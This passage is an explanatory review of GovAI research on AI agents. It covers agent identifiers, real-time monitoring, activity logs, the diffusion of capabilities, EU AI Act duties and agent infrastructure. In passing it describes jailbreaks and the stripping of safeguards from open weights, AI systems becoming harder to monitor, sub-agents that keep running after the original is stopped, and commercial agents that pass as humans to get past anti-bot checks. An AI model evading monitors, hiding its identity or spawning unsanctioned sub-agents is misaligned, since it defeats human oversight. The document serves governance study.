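# Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI on AI agents, visibility and societal adaptation

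## Why study AI agents and their effects after release?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit organisation that researches how governments and companies should handle the risks of artificial intelligence. It focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded it in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It became independent in 2021, and Ben Garfinkel now leads it.

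In 2024, GovAI researchers and their co-authors published two papers about AI systems that people are already using. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) asks how to find out what AI agents are doing. An AI agent is, roughly, a system that acts in the world to achieve goals over many steps with little human supervision. "Visibility" here means information about who uses such systems, and where, why and how. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) asks how society can reduce the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread. Four of the visibility paper's twelve authors and three of the adaptation paper's five worked at GovAI, including Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, who worked on both. The rest came mostly from universities, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. The papers present their authors' views, not GovAI's official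 position.

Both groups assume, for different reasons, that decisions made before release cannot manage every risk. Chan's group is mainly concerned with what people do to a system after its developer has finished with it. Bernardi's group expects that more and more developers will be able to build risky systems and that some of them will take no precautions.

### What makes a system an agent

Scholars in different fields mean different things by "agent", and Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to settle the matter with a yes-or-no definition. They name four features, each a matter of degree. The more of them a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency it has:

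- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon

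Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot, by contrast, may run for weeks without an operator and still not count as an agent in this sense, because it works only within its factory and affects only the product it makes.

The 2024 visibility paper combines the four features into one definition. It does not count the foundation models of the time (large general-purpose models that other products are built on) as agents in themselves. Such a model becomes more agentic when someone, not necessarily the company that trained it, adds "scaffolding", which is software that supplies it with prompts, memory, planning steps and access to outside tools. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses the same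 four features. The features suit research better than law because they are matters of degree, with no cut-off for a regulator to apply.

Chan and colleagues do not shift any moral responsibility onto software by calling it an agent. They compare this to a court holding an employer liable for negligent hiring. It therefore matters which people and companies are involved with an agent. Suppose a man asks a travel app to get him to Lisbon by Friday, and an agent in the app buys a ticket on an airline's website. He is the user. The company that runs the agent and serves it to him is the deployer. The laboratory that trained the underlying model is a developer, and so is whoever wrote the scaffolding. The airline is a service provider, the operator of an outside site that the agent uses. One company can fill several of these roles or only one. Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its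 products without having developed it. The deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The airline sees only the requests that reach its site and may not know that software sent them.

### Five risks

According to the visibility paper, agents differ from other AI systems because they can take the human out of the loop. An agent can perform several consequential actions before anyone notices. Its performance also depends less on the skill of the person using it.

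AI agents could make malicious use easier by reducing the skill it requires. Criminals already use AI to clone voices for scams, but harder crimes still take expertise and time. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents as capable as human scientists might help a group with no trained chemists or biologists develop a chemical or biological weapon.

Honest users may rely on agents too much. They may give agents legal or financial work because a lawyer is slower and more expensive, and then lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. A business may hesitate to switch off a faulty agent if doing so would make other systems fail or help competitors. Once government services or infrastructure depend on agents, a malfunction could affect a whole society, and the companies supplying the agents would hold a lot of power.

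Some harms from AI agents would be delayed and diffuse. One hypothetical example in this research is an agent with the standing goal of finding and hiring the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens résumés, conducts interviews, chooses the recruits and analyses their performance. Bias in such an agent might go unnoticed for years, and its worst effects might be visible only to someone comparing many companies.

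Other harms arise only when there is more than one agent. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading algorithms entered a destabilising feedback loop, and agents could do the same. Agents that share a foundation model may also share its weaknesses, so one flaw could cause many failures at once. An agent may also create sub-agents, for instance by calling copies of itself or training another model to do part of the job. Each sub-agent can malfunction or come under attack, and stopping the original may leave the others running. The authors knew of no method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

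In early 2024, most of this was anticipated rather than observed. The evidence came largely from older technology such as trading algorithms and social media, and the authors acknowledged that agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. Those limitations are now a weaker reason to wait. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the "50% horizon" of the model Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly two billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. The number of agents doesn't measure harm, but it matters a great deal for risks that arise only in aggregate.

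### What testing before release misses

A developer tests a system under particular conditions. Afterwards, users and deployers can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), connect it to new tools, or write scaffolding that makes it better at pursuing goals. Even two instances (running copies) of the same system may have different tools and instructions. A model that behaved well when tested as a chatbot may later have access to a mailbox and a bank account, and instructions to clear a backlog of work by a deadline.

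Developers could catch some problems by attaching a mailbox and a bank login during the test, and more such testing would be welcome. But nobody can try every combination of tools, instructions and other agents, and some of the tools won't exist yet. A test of a few weeks also couldn't reveal the hiring agent's slow bias. Chan concludes in a blog summary of the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, that assessments before release are useful but cannot completely substitute for visibility afterwards.

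Outsiders often cannot see the results of earlier tests either. Fewer than 10% of the systems in *The AI Agent Index* report external safety evaluations, and 19.4% disclose a formal safety policy. These figures count disclosures, so developers may be testing more than they publish.

Chan and colleagues also point out that people rarely rely on an initial check alone when they delegate to others. Employers supervise their staff and review their work, and shareholders demand audits. The paper's three proposals (agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs) would apply similar oversight to agents. They would cover agents that an organisation builds only for its own use, which could matter a lot for a bank or a cloud company. An agent that gives both financial and legal advice would also not fall clearly under either the financial or the legal regulator, which have traditionally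 worked separately, and neither could revise its rules sensibly without knowing what such agents do.

### Why controlling capabilities is not enough

Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying intervention" for any measure that changes which AI capabilities developers create or who can get them. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing it in stages. They want society to keep these measures and add adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They give three reasons why they think capability-modifying interventions are insufficient.

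One reason to study AI after release is that safeguards fail. Some developers leave them out. Mistral, for example, released some models without them so that users could test and refine moderation for themselves. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, a small team can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Users without the weights can get round many safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Weights can also leak. Llama's weights appeared online a week after Meta made the model available to researchers on request. The authors concede that some safeguards, such as making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, are harder to undo, and that failures had done relatively limited damage by 2024.

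Restrictions also block good uses. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology to hinder a bioterrorist, students and scientists fighting disease lose it too. Withholding a model's weights prevents some abuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to examine the model or build on it.

The remaining reason is that the cost of training a model with a given level of capability falls over time. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took at least $4.6 million worth of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If governments tried to control every model above a fixed level of capability, they would have to supervise ever smaller organisations and perhaps, one day, private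 individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think this is neither practical nor desirable.

### Testing the cost argument

The reasoning comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *H*(*i*), and algorithms convert those operations into performance, so that

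*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

As chips and algorithms improve, the same investment buys better AI performance each year. Reaching a given level of performance also requires less investment, which allows new developers to enter the field (the "access effect"). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

More recent figures look even more dramatic, but they measure the cost of using a trained model, not the cost of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question; less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004. The decline for a given performance level slows over time, from 66%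 a quarter at first to 32% a quarter after two years. Cheaper use brings in more users, but a deployer can still filter requests or close accounts if people reach the model through it. No deployer has that control over the new developers who enter when training becomes cheaper.

Even for the price of using models, the size of the fall depends on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusts posted prices for model quality and finds a decline of 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halve annually. Dropping benchmarks that show signs of contamination changes that estimate by 0.49. The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models process far more text per task. This last result is probably more relevant to agents, which work through long tasks, and it makes the 13-fold figure a poor guide to what their labour will cost.

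Downloadable models are better evidence of diffusion, since anyone who downloads one avoids the cost of training it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. The gap has not narrowed steadily. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Mozilla, an advocate of open models, report mostly somewhat longer gaps on other measures.

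| What the comparison covers | Lag behind closed models | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, best open-weight model | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can handle | about 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | a year or less | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

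So the conclusion Bernardi and colleagues drew from GPT-3 still holds, although open release now accounts for much of the effect they attributed to cheaper training.

However, cheaper training also helps the richest developers. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a company that keeps its spending constant gets better performance each year, so large investors continue to discover new capabilities first. In practice, large investors have also raised their spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, though this covers much more than training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones, so small developers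 do not get the full gain. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the index that Mozilla cites were all closed.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast from GovAI's fellowship programme, supports both sides of the dispute. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 training operations, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. But they expect only 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. That is a median forecast with a range of 6 to 35, and it extrapolates from data for 2017 to 2023.

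Whether controls on those few models are enough depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from the newest and most capable models, a regulator has perhaps one or two dozen to watch each year, and Bernardi and colleagues agree that controls based on a model's capability relative to others may remain more feasible. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, that ability will eventually reach people whom no regulator is watching, and controls can only delay this. On the figures for 2026, the delay is about three to seven months from a closed model's public release, plus the time the developer kept it private. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the delay to find flaws with the stronger model before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even a superior model gives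 little protection.

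## What information about AI agents should be collected, and who should hold it?

If restrictions on a dangerous capability only delay its spread, someone has to find out how people use AI agents once they have them. Chan and colleagues assess three ways of doing so. Identifiers let other parties know that they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring checks for problems while the agent is working, and activity logs let investigators reconstruct what it did. All three start with the deployer, which can already see the agent's inputs and outputs.

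For each measure, Chan and colleagues describe lighter and more intrusive versions. They think companies should collect more information where the risk is higher. An agent that trades shares, for example, might be monitored at least as strictly as a human trader. But they want more research into the measures and their side effects, and do not ask governments to mandate any of them now.

### Agent identifiers

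A watermark in an AI-generated picture is a simple identifier, but it covers only the picture. Chan and colleagues want identifiers that also cover an agent's actions, such as making a purchase or sending a request to a bank's computer.

Which outputs carry an identifier depends partly on their format and partly on what the agent is doing. An image can hold a watermark, though a determined user may be able to remove it. A request to an outside service can carry an identifier in a header, a line of text sent with the request. A purchase may need an identifier every time, while a request for computing power might need one only above a certain amount.

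The designer also has to decide who can see the mark. When an agent makes a payment, the mark could be visible to the bank, the recipient, the operator of the payment software or all of them. Other agents may need to see it too, if anyone is to spot problems that arise between agents.

The mark can show only that an agent was involved, or it can identify a particular instance. The general version is enough to tell people they are talking to software. Tracing harm to a user and a deployer requires a unique identifier, and the deployer may need cryptography to prove where the agent came from.

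Chan and colleagues call the further information attached to an identifier an "agent card". It could cover:

- the underlying system: test results, earlier incidents, and the models or components it depends on
- the instance: who or what created it, its goal, tools and permissions, the sector it works in, how long it will run, how many people it could affect, and how easily a human can oversee it
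- the people and companies involved: the user, the developers, the company whose hardware runs the agent, and anyone the agent has dealt with

The goal entry would record both what the user asked for and what the agent appears to be achieving. A difference between the two could be an early sign of a malfunction.

If people report an agent for running a financial scam and its transactions carry an identifier, a regulator can look up the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. A service provider could use the card earlier, to refuse agents that don't meet its security standards. But the card's usefulness depends on its accuracy, and a scammer is unlikely to describe the agent's goal honestly. Entries that the deployer can fill in from its own records, such as the model and the account holder, are probably more useful than those that depend on the user.

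### Real-time monitoring

A monitor is software that checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. It works best with clear rules. It can detect when an agent uses a forbidden tool, leaks sensitive information or exceeds a usage limit, and it can also flag behaviour that is merely unusual.

It can also flag an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, even if the agent has done nothing wrong, because a failure by an influential agent would do more damage. Signs of growing influence include very large transactions, heavy use of computing power and large numbers of sub-agents. The deployer might pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The user could ask for a human to review the decision.

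None of this requires a permanent record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages immediately without storing the chat. This matters to businesses that do not want a supplier to store their trade secrets. By early 2024, some cloud companies offered language models with no logging, subject to real-time checks for abuse, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

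The case for monitoring without storage is weaker when the problem involves several agents. Thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time could crash a market, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. Collusion on prices may be detectable only because the agents' prices move together. To detect this, a monitor must use identifiers to work out which agents were dealing with one another and compare their behaviour over time, which requires storing some data, even if only running totals.

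Noam Kolt, a law professor who co-wrote the visibility paper, has broader doubts. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* argues that monitoring and other traditional ways of controlling people who act on our behalf may not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Automation helps with speed, since software can check actions about as fast as an agent takes them. It helps less with interpretability, because a monitor may detect a payment but not the agent's reason for making it. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this is getting worse. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the features that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. Regulators are further removed from agents' actions than deployers are, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that occasional checks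 do not equip them to oversee agents or to step in when necessary.

### Activity logs

Logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, and sometimes changes to the agent itself, such as an update to its weights. A deployer could keep separate logs for tool use, written reasoning and memory, and service providers could keep their own logs. The deployer's log is better for seeing how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, while the service provider's log is better for seeing what effect the tool had.

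A deployer might log only summaries or a sample of an agent's actions, while a regulator might require a complete record in high-risk settings. More detailed logs help investigators, but they cost more, take more expertise to analyse and expose more about the user.

Deciding how long to keep logs is harder, because harm may appear after the agent has stopped running. A user can also replace an agent with a new one that has the same instructions and memory, and an investigator would then need to read both agents' logs as one history. Combining the logs of different agents could also show how a fault spread from one to the next, or whether the agents were communicating in ways they shouldn't.

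### A hiring agent under the three measures

The following details are illustrative, because Chan and colleagues do not apply the three measures to their hiring agent. Suppose the agent gradually learns to mark down applicants with a career gap.

An identifier on the agent's messages lets applicants know that software interviewed them. A regulator can learn from the card which model the agent uses, which company is responsible and that the agent makes the final decision. If several rejected applicants complain, the regulator can see that they all dealt with the same agent. But the card includes nothing about career gaps, because nobody gave the agent a goal involving them.

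A monitor would catch the agent if it sent a medical record to the wrong address or offered a salary above its limit. It would probably miss the bias, because each rejection comes with a plausible reason and the bias shows only in the pattern across rejections.

The pattern can be detected in the logs if there are enough of them. If the agent accepts 20% of applicants without a gap and 17% of equally qualified applicants with one, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,600 applicants in each group. A company that gets 1,000 applicants a year in each group would have to keep its logs for more than two and a half years.

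Ten such companies using the same agent could reach that number in about three months by pooling their logs. If the bias grew over time, an investigator would still need the early logs to see when it began. The agent also assesses the people it hires, so the investigator would need evidence of their performance from another source.

### Agents that users run themselves

Some agents have no deployer. A user can download a model and run it on rented or private hardware, or build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which is significant enough alone to justify oversight. In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That reason is weaker now that the best downloadable models are only a few months behind the most capable ones.

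Compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware, could fill part of the gap. They could notice a very large deployment by the computing power it uses and ask the customer to prove that visibility measures are in place. Most businesses rent computing by default, and renting can be cheaper than owning. But a small deployment would not stand out, and providers cannot see an agent that runs on somebody's own graphics card.

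Service providers have a different kind of leverage, because agents need their services. A bank could refuse any agent without an identifier from a deployer it trusts. The user could then have the agent click through the bank's ordinary website, as a person would, instead of using its API, the interface built for software. The bank could try to detect this or ask for proof of identity before a risky action, but an agent might forge or steal the documents. Chan and colleagues expect that many users will choose APIs anyway because they are easier. That seems plausible for users with nothing to hide, but a bank has the least reason to worry about those users.

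### Privacy and concentration of power

When agents do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, a record of the agents' activity is close to a record of those people's lives. It may also be easier to compile, since so much of the activity passes through a few deployers, and a government or deployer could abuse it. Involving compute providers increases the risk, because a handful of them dominate the market and any with poor security could expose many people's data at once.

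Chan and colleagues reply that each party should get the minimum access it needs. A researcher might see only totals, while an investigator could get a named user's log after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a set threshold so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. Users could also have a trust control their records on their behalf. These safeguards limit who reads the logs, but a hacker could still steal them from a deployer that keeps them. For low-risk agents, it may be better to monitor activity without storing logs.

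Visibility rules could also strengthen the largest deployers. If banks and shops accept only agents from approved companies, users will have to choose one of those companies, even if it logs too much or serves their language badly. People who build their own agents would be shut out. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, open-source tools for adding identifiers, and free certification modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Governments could also limit any requirement to risky services, such as platforms that handle pathogens, or to larger businesses. Or they could reduce the legal liability of users who comply and let everyone else keep their access.

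The drawback of these replies is that if anyone can get a free identifier, fraudsters can too. A Let's Encrypt certificate confirms that its holder controls a website, but not that the holder is honest. The authors concede that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use. A scheme strict enough to keep criminals out will also exclude some independent users, so it is easiest to defend for a few dangerous services, such as ordering pathogens, which few people have a good reason to do through an anonymous agent.

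Chan and colleagues also admit that visibility alone is not enough, because people harmed by agents may lack the power to do anything about it. A job applicant who learns from a log that a hiring agent was biased still needs a law to invoke and a court or regulator willing to act.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

Practice is well behind these proposals. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each, eight of them on safety. Of the resulting 240 safety entries, 135 were empty. Several of their other findings bear directly on identifiers and records:

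| Practice | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that the agent is AI | 21 |
| Stable public identification that websites can check | 7 |
| Web traffic that resembles a person using Chrome | 6 |
| Cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |

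Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave it to their business customers to tell people they are dealing with AI.

Staufer and colleagues based the figures on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, so a company may do more than it publishes. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that companies build only for internal use.

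Still, the findings weaken the hope that ordinary users will stick to APIs and that only criminals will disguise their agents. The makers of Browser Use advertise that their agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching content for a user works just like a human assistant, and so need not obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. Commercial developers are openly using the workaround that Chan and colleagues described in 2024, and at least one defends it on principle.

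### EU rules in December 2026

The logging duties in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act and the disclosure duties in Article 50 overlap with two of the three measures. The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

Article 12 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Recruitment agents are in that class, so the rule would cover the hiring agent. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are not necessarily high-risk, and the logging duty may not apply to an agent that books holidays.

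The duty does not apply yet, even for hiring. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply that August. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Employment is in the earlier group, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Once the duty applies, the Act's 2024 text requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. In the illustration above, six months would cover about 500 applicants in each group, too few to detect the bias reliably from one company's logs.

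Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph gives people a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this works for agents. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A maker who cannot predict whether an agent will deal with people should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The hiring agent should therefore already be identifying itself to candidates. But the first paragraph covers only dealings with people, so it excludes background calls between AI systems whose output no person is supposed to receive, and presumably also a ticket request that only an airline's server reads.

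The second paragraph of Article 50 might close that gap. It requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a GovAI policy brief, Chan (2025) argues that it probably also covers web requests and browser actions such as clicks. The Act's definition of an AI system lists decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments" among a system's outputs, and software often represents an agent's actions as text. One of Chan's concerns is that people could mistake agents' likes and shares on social media for genuine opinion. Labeling a web request could be as simple as adding a line of text to it. A digital signature could also let the recipient check who made the label and whether anyone had altered it.

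Removing the label is just as simple. Chan replies that recipients might start to demand labels and reject requests without them, which brings back the problem of excluding independent users. A label that shows only that AI was involved will also be less informative as agents become common, and knowing whose agent it is would help more. Chan thought Article 50 did not require this disclosure. The Commission's later guidelines do call for it, but only under the article's first paragraph, which applies when an agent deals with people.

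The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If Chan's reading is right, companies that leave their agents' web requests unmarked could already be fined. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

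## How could an agent's actions be traced, stopped or undone?

If a request is labelled only as coming from an AI, a bank cannot tell which of many running agents sent it, or whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance its own ID. The paper treats an instance as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find that plane's maintenance and incident records.

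Each instance of an AI system needs its own ID because an attacker may hijack one copy, or a user may give it harmful instructions, while the other copies behave normally. Existing identifiers don't separate instances well. An API token, the code that gives software access to a service, usually identifies only a user or a device, and only to that service. If a forum revokes a spamming agent's token, the agent can continue elsewhere. A name in the request doesn't reliably identify an instance either, because any attacker can copy it.

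### What an agent ID contains

The simplest identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The first part is the same for every instance of a system and changes when the underlying model changes. The second part identifies a single instance. The identifier also contains or links to the kind of information found in an agent card. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest including the developer's documentation of the system, a database of the system's past incidents, and the identifiers of related instances.

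Links between agents' IDs matter when an agent creates sub-agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a personalised influence campaign, and it creates one sub-agent for each target. If every sub-agent's ID links to the original agent's ID, an investigator who finds one sub-agent can trace the campaign to the original agent.

A deployer can add such links only when it can see a new instance start. It would issue a new ID for a new chat and keep the old ID when a user reloads a chat. But a user can paste an old conversation into a new session, which breaks the link, or combine two instances in private software that the deployer never sees. The deployer could look for similarities in the inputs to all of a user's instances, but Chan and colleagues think such an intrusive check may suit only high-stakes settings. IDs therefore only partly solve the problem of undetected sub-agents.

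### Three attacks on an ID

A recipient has to be able to check that an ID is genuine and belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks and suggest an existing technology against each:

- Tampering: an attacker alters the ID on its way to the recipient. TLS, the encryption that secure websites already use, prevents this.
- A forged ID: an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a trusted deployer. The real deployer can sign its IDs digitally, and a third party can confirm who owns the signing key.
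- A genuine ID on the wrong agent: an attacker copies a real ID and uses it for another agent. The deployer can bind the ID to particular outputs, much as the C2PA standard binds information about a picture's origin to the picture.

These checks establish who issued an ID, but the information in it may still be wrong. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original documentation. A user can also lend out an ID, or hand over whatever the agent buys, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. If the checks fail, an innocent user may be blamed for somebody else's agent, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

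### Tracing a scam call

In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each calls victims through a telephone service. The service receives each sub-agent's ID, which names the deployer and links to the original agent. It stores the ID in the call detail record, the entry that telephone companies keep for every call.

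When victims complain, the telephone company tells the police, who look up the records and contact the deployers. The police may need a warrant to see the deployers' logs. They then follow the links between IDs from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

Chan and colleagues concede that the police might not need IDs. If the telephone company had recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses, internet providers could trace them. That could take longer, so IDs might only save investigators time.

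The scammer could also choose deployers that do not issue IDs, or run the agents privately. The authors suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect agents without an ID. But the company would first have to recognise them as agents, which is hard when people and ordinary software use the same service.

Given these problems, the paper recommends only limited experiments. For example, a payment service might restrict how often an agent without an ID can make transactions, but it should still serve that agent.

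### Nine kinds of agent infrastructure

An ID is of little use unless other organisations recognise it and can act on it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats IDs as one part of "agent infrastructure", the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape their interactions and effects. The paper compares training an agent to behave well to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that road safety also requires.

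| Function | Kind of infrastructure | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Link an agent or its actions to a person or company |
| Attribution | Certification | Make, check and withdraw claims about an agent |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify an instance and provide information about it |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from other traffic |
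| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag an agent's action and let someone intervene |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Give agents common rules and systems for exchanging messages |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements between agents, for example through escrow |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collect and respond to reports of events that could cause harm |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or reverse an agent's actions |

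A company can benefit from an oversight layer or a rollback system for its own agents even if hardly anyone else adopts one, but an agent ID or a communication protocol is useful only if other parties can read it.

### Knowing who is responsible

An agent ID can identify an instance without revealing who is behind it. Identity binding means verifying a person's or company's identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep that identity private and release it only for a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

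Binding would make it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite the case of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with software and streaming it through fake accounts. Binding's main weakness is that somebody must collect and protect users' identities, which raises the privacy objections already discussed. Whistleblowers in particular have good reasons to stay anonymous.

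Certification would let an outsider check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Some claims may be impossible to verify with current science, including a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

Even when a claim is easy to check, the certifier may not check it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often checked nothing. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. They describe this as adverse selection, in which a seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that could not earn trust otherwise. Agent certificates could have the same problem unless someone supervises the certifiers.

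### Separate channels for agents

An agent channel is a separate route into a service for agents, such as an interface built for them. If a malicious prompt started spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the agents' route and leave the human one open. Hospitals already separate parts of their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest.

The main weakness of this plan is that closing a channel does not stop agents that use the ordinary website. In 2025, Chan and colleagues hoped that agents would prefer their own channel because agents still struggled with websites designed for people, but warned that this incentive might not last. Some commercial agents already browse much as people do.

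Marro, Chan and colleagues propose in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that website owners publish a small file, `agent-permissions.json`, that lists which interactions they allow and points agents to an API where one exists. Owners could then block only the agents that break the rules instead of blocking all of them. The file cannot enforce these rules, so it helps mainly with agents whose makers intend to comply.

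### Reporting and reversing harm

A deployer may never see the harm its agent does to someone else. For example, if agent A sends malicious code to agent B, A's deployer sees the message but not what happens to B. Incident reporting would let people and other agents report such events, and it could cover agents that have no deployer.

But investigators may be unable to follow up a report about an anonymous agent, and attackers could use agents to flood the reporting system with convincing false reports. Companies may also keep quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could reduce that fear, though Chan and colleagues think holding anyone accountable will probably require government intervention.

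Investigators also need evidence of what caused an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes into the system itself, its context (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page) and errors in its reasoning (such as misunderstanding the user). Public reports rarely contain enough information to distinguish these, so the paper recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and give them to investigators on request.

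Rollbacks apply when an agent's action is reversible. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and a message service could withdraw a malicious prompt before more agents read it. But nobody can undo a physical injury or the theft of a secret.

Rollbacks can also create moral hazard. If users can easily undo an agent's mistakes at a shop's expense, they have less reason to supervise the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying a premium or an excess.

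### Standards and lock-in

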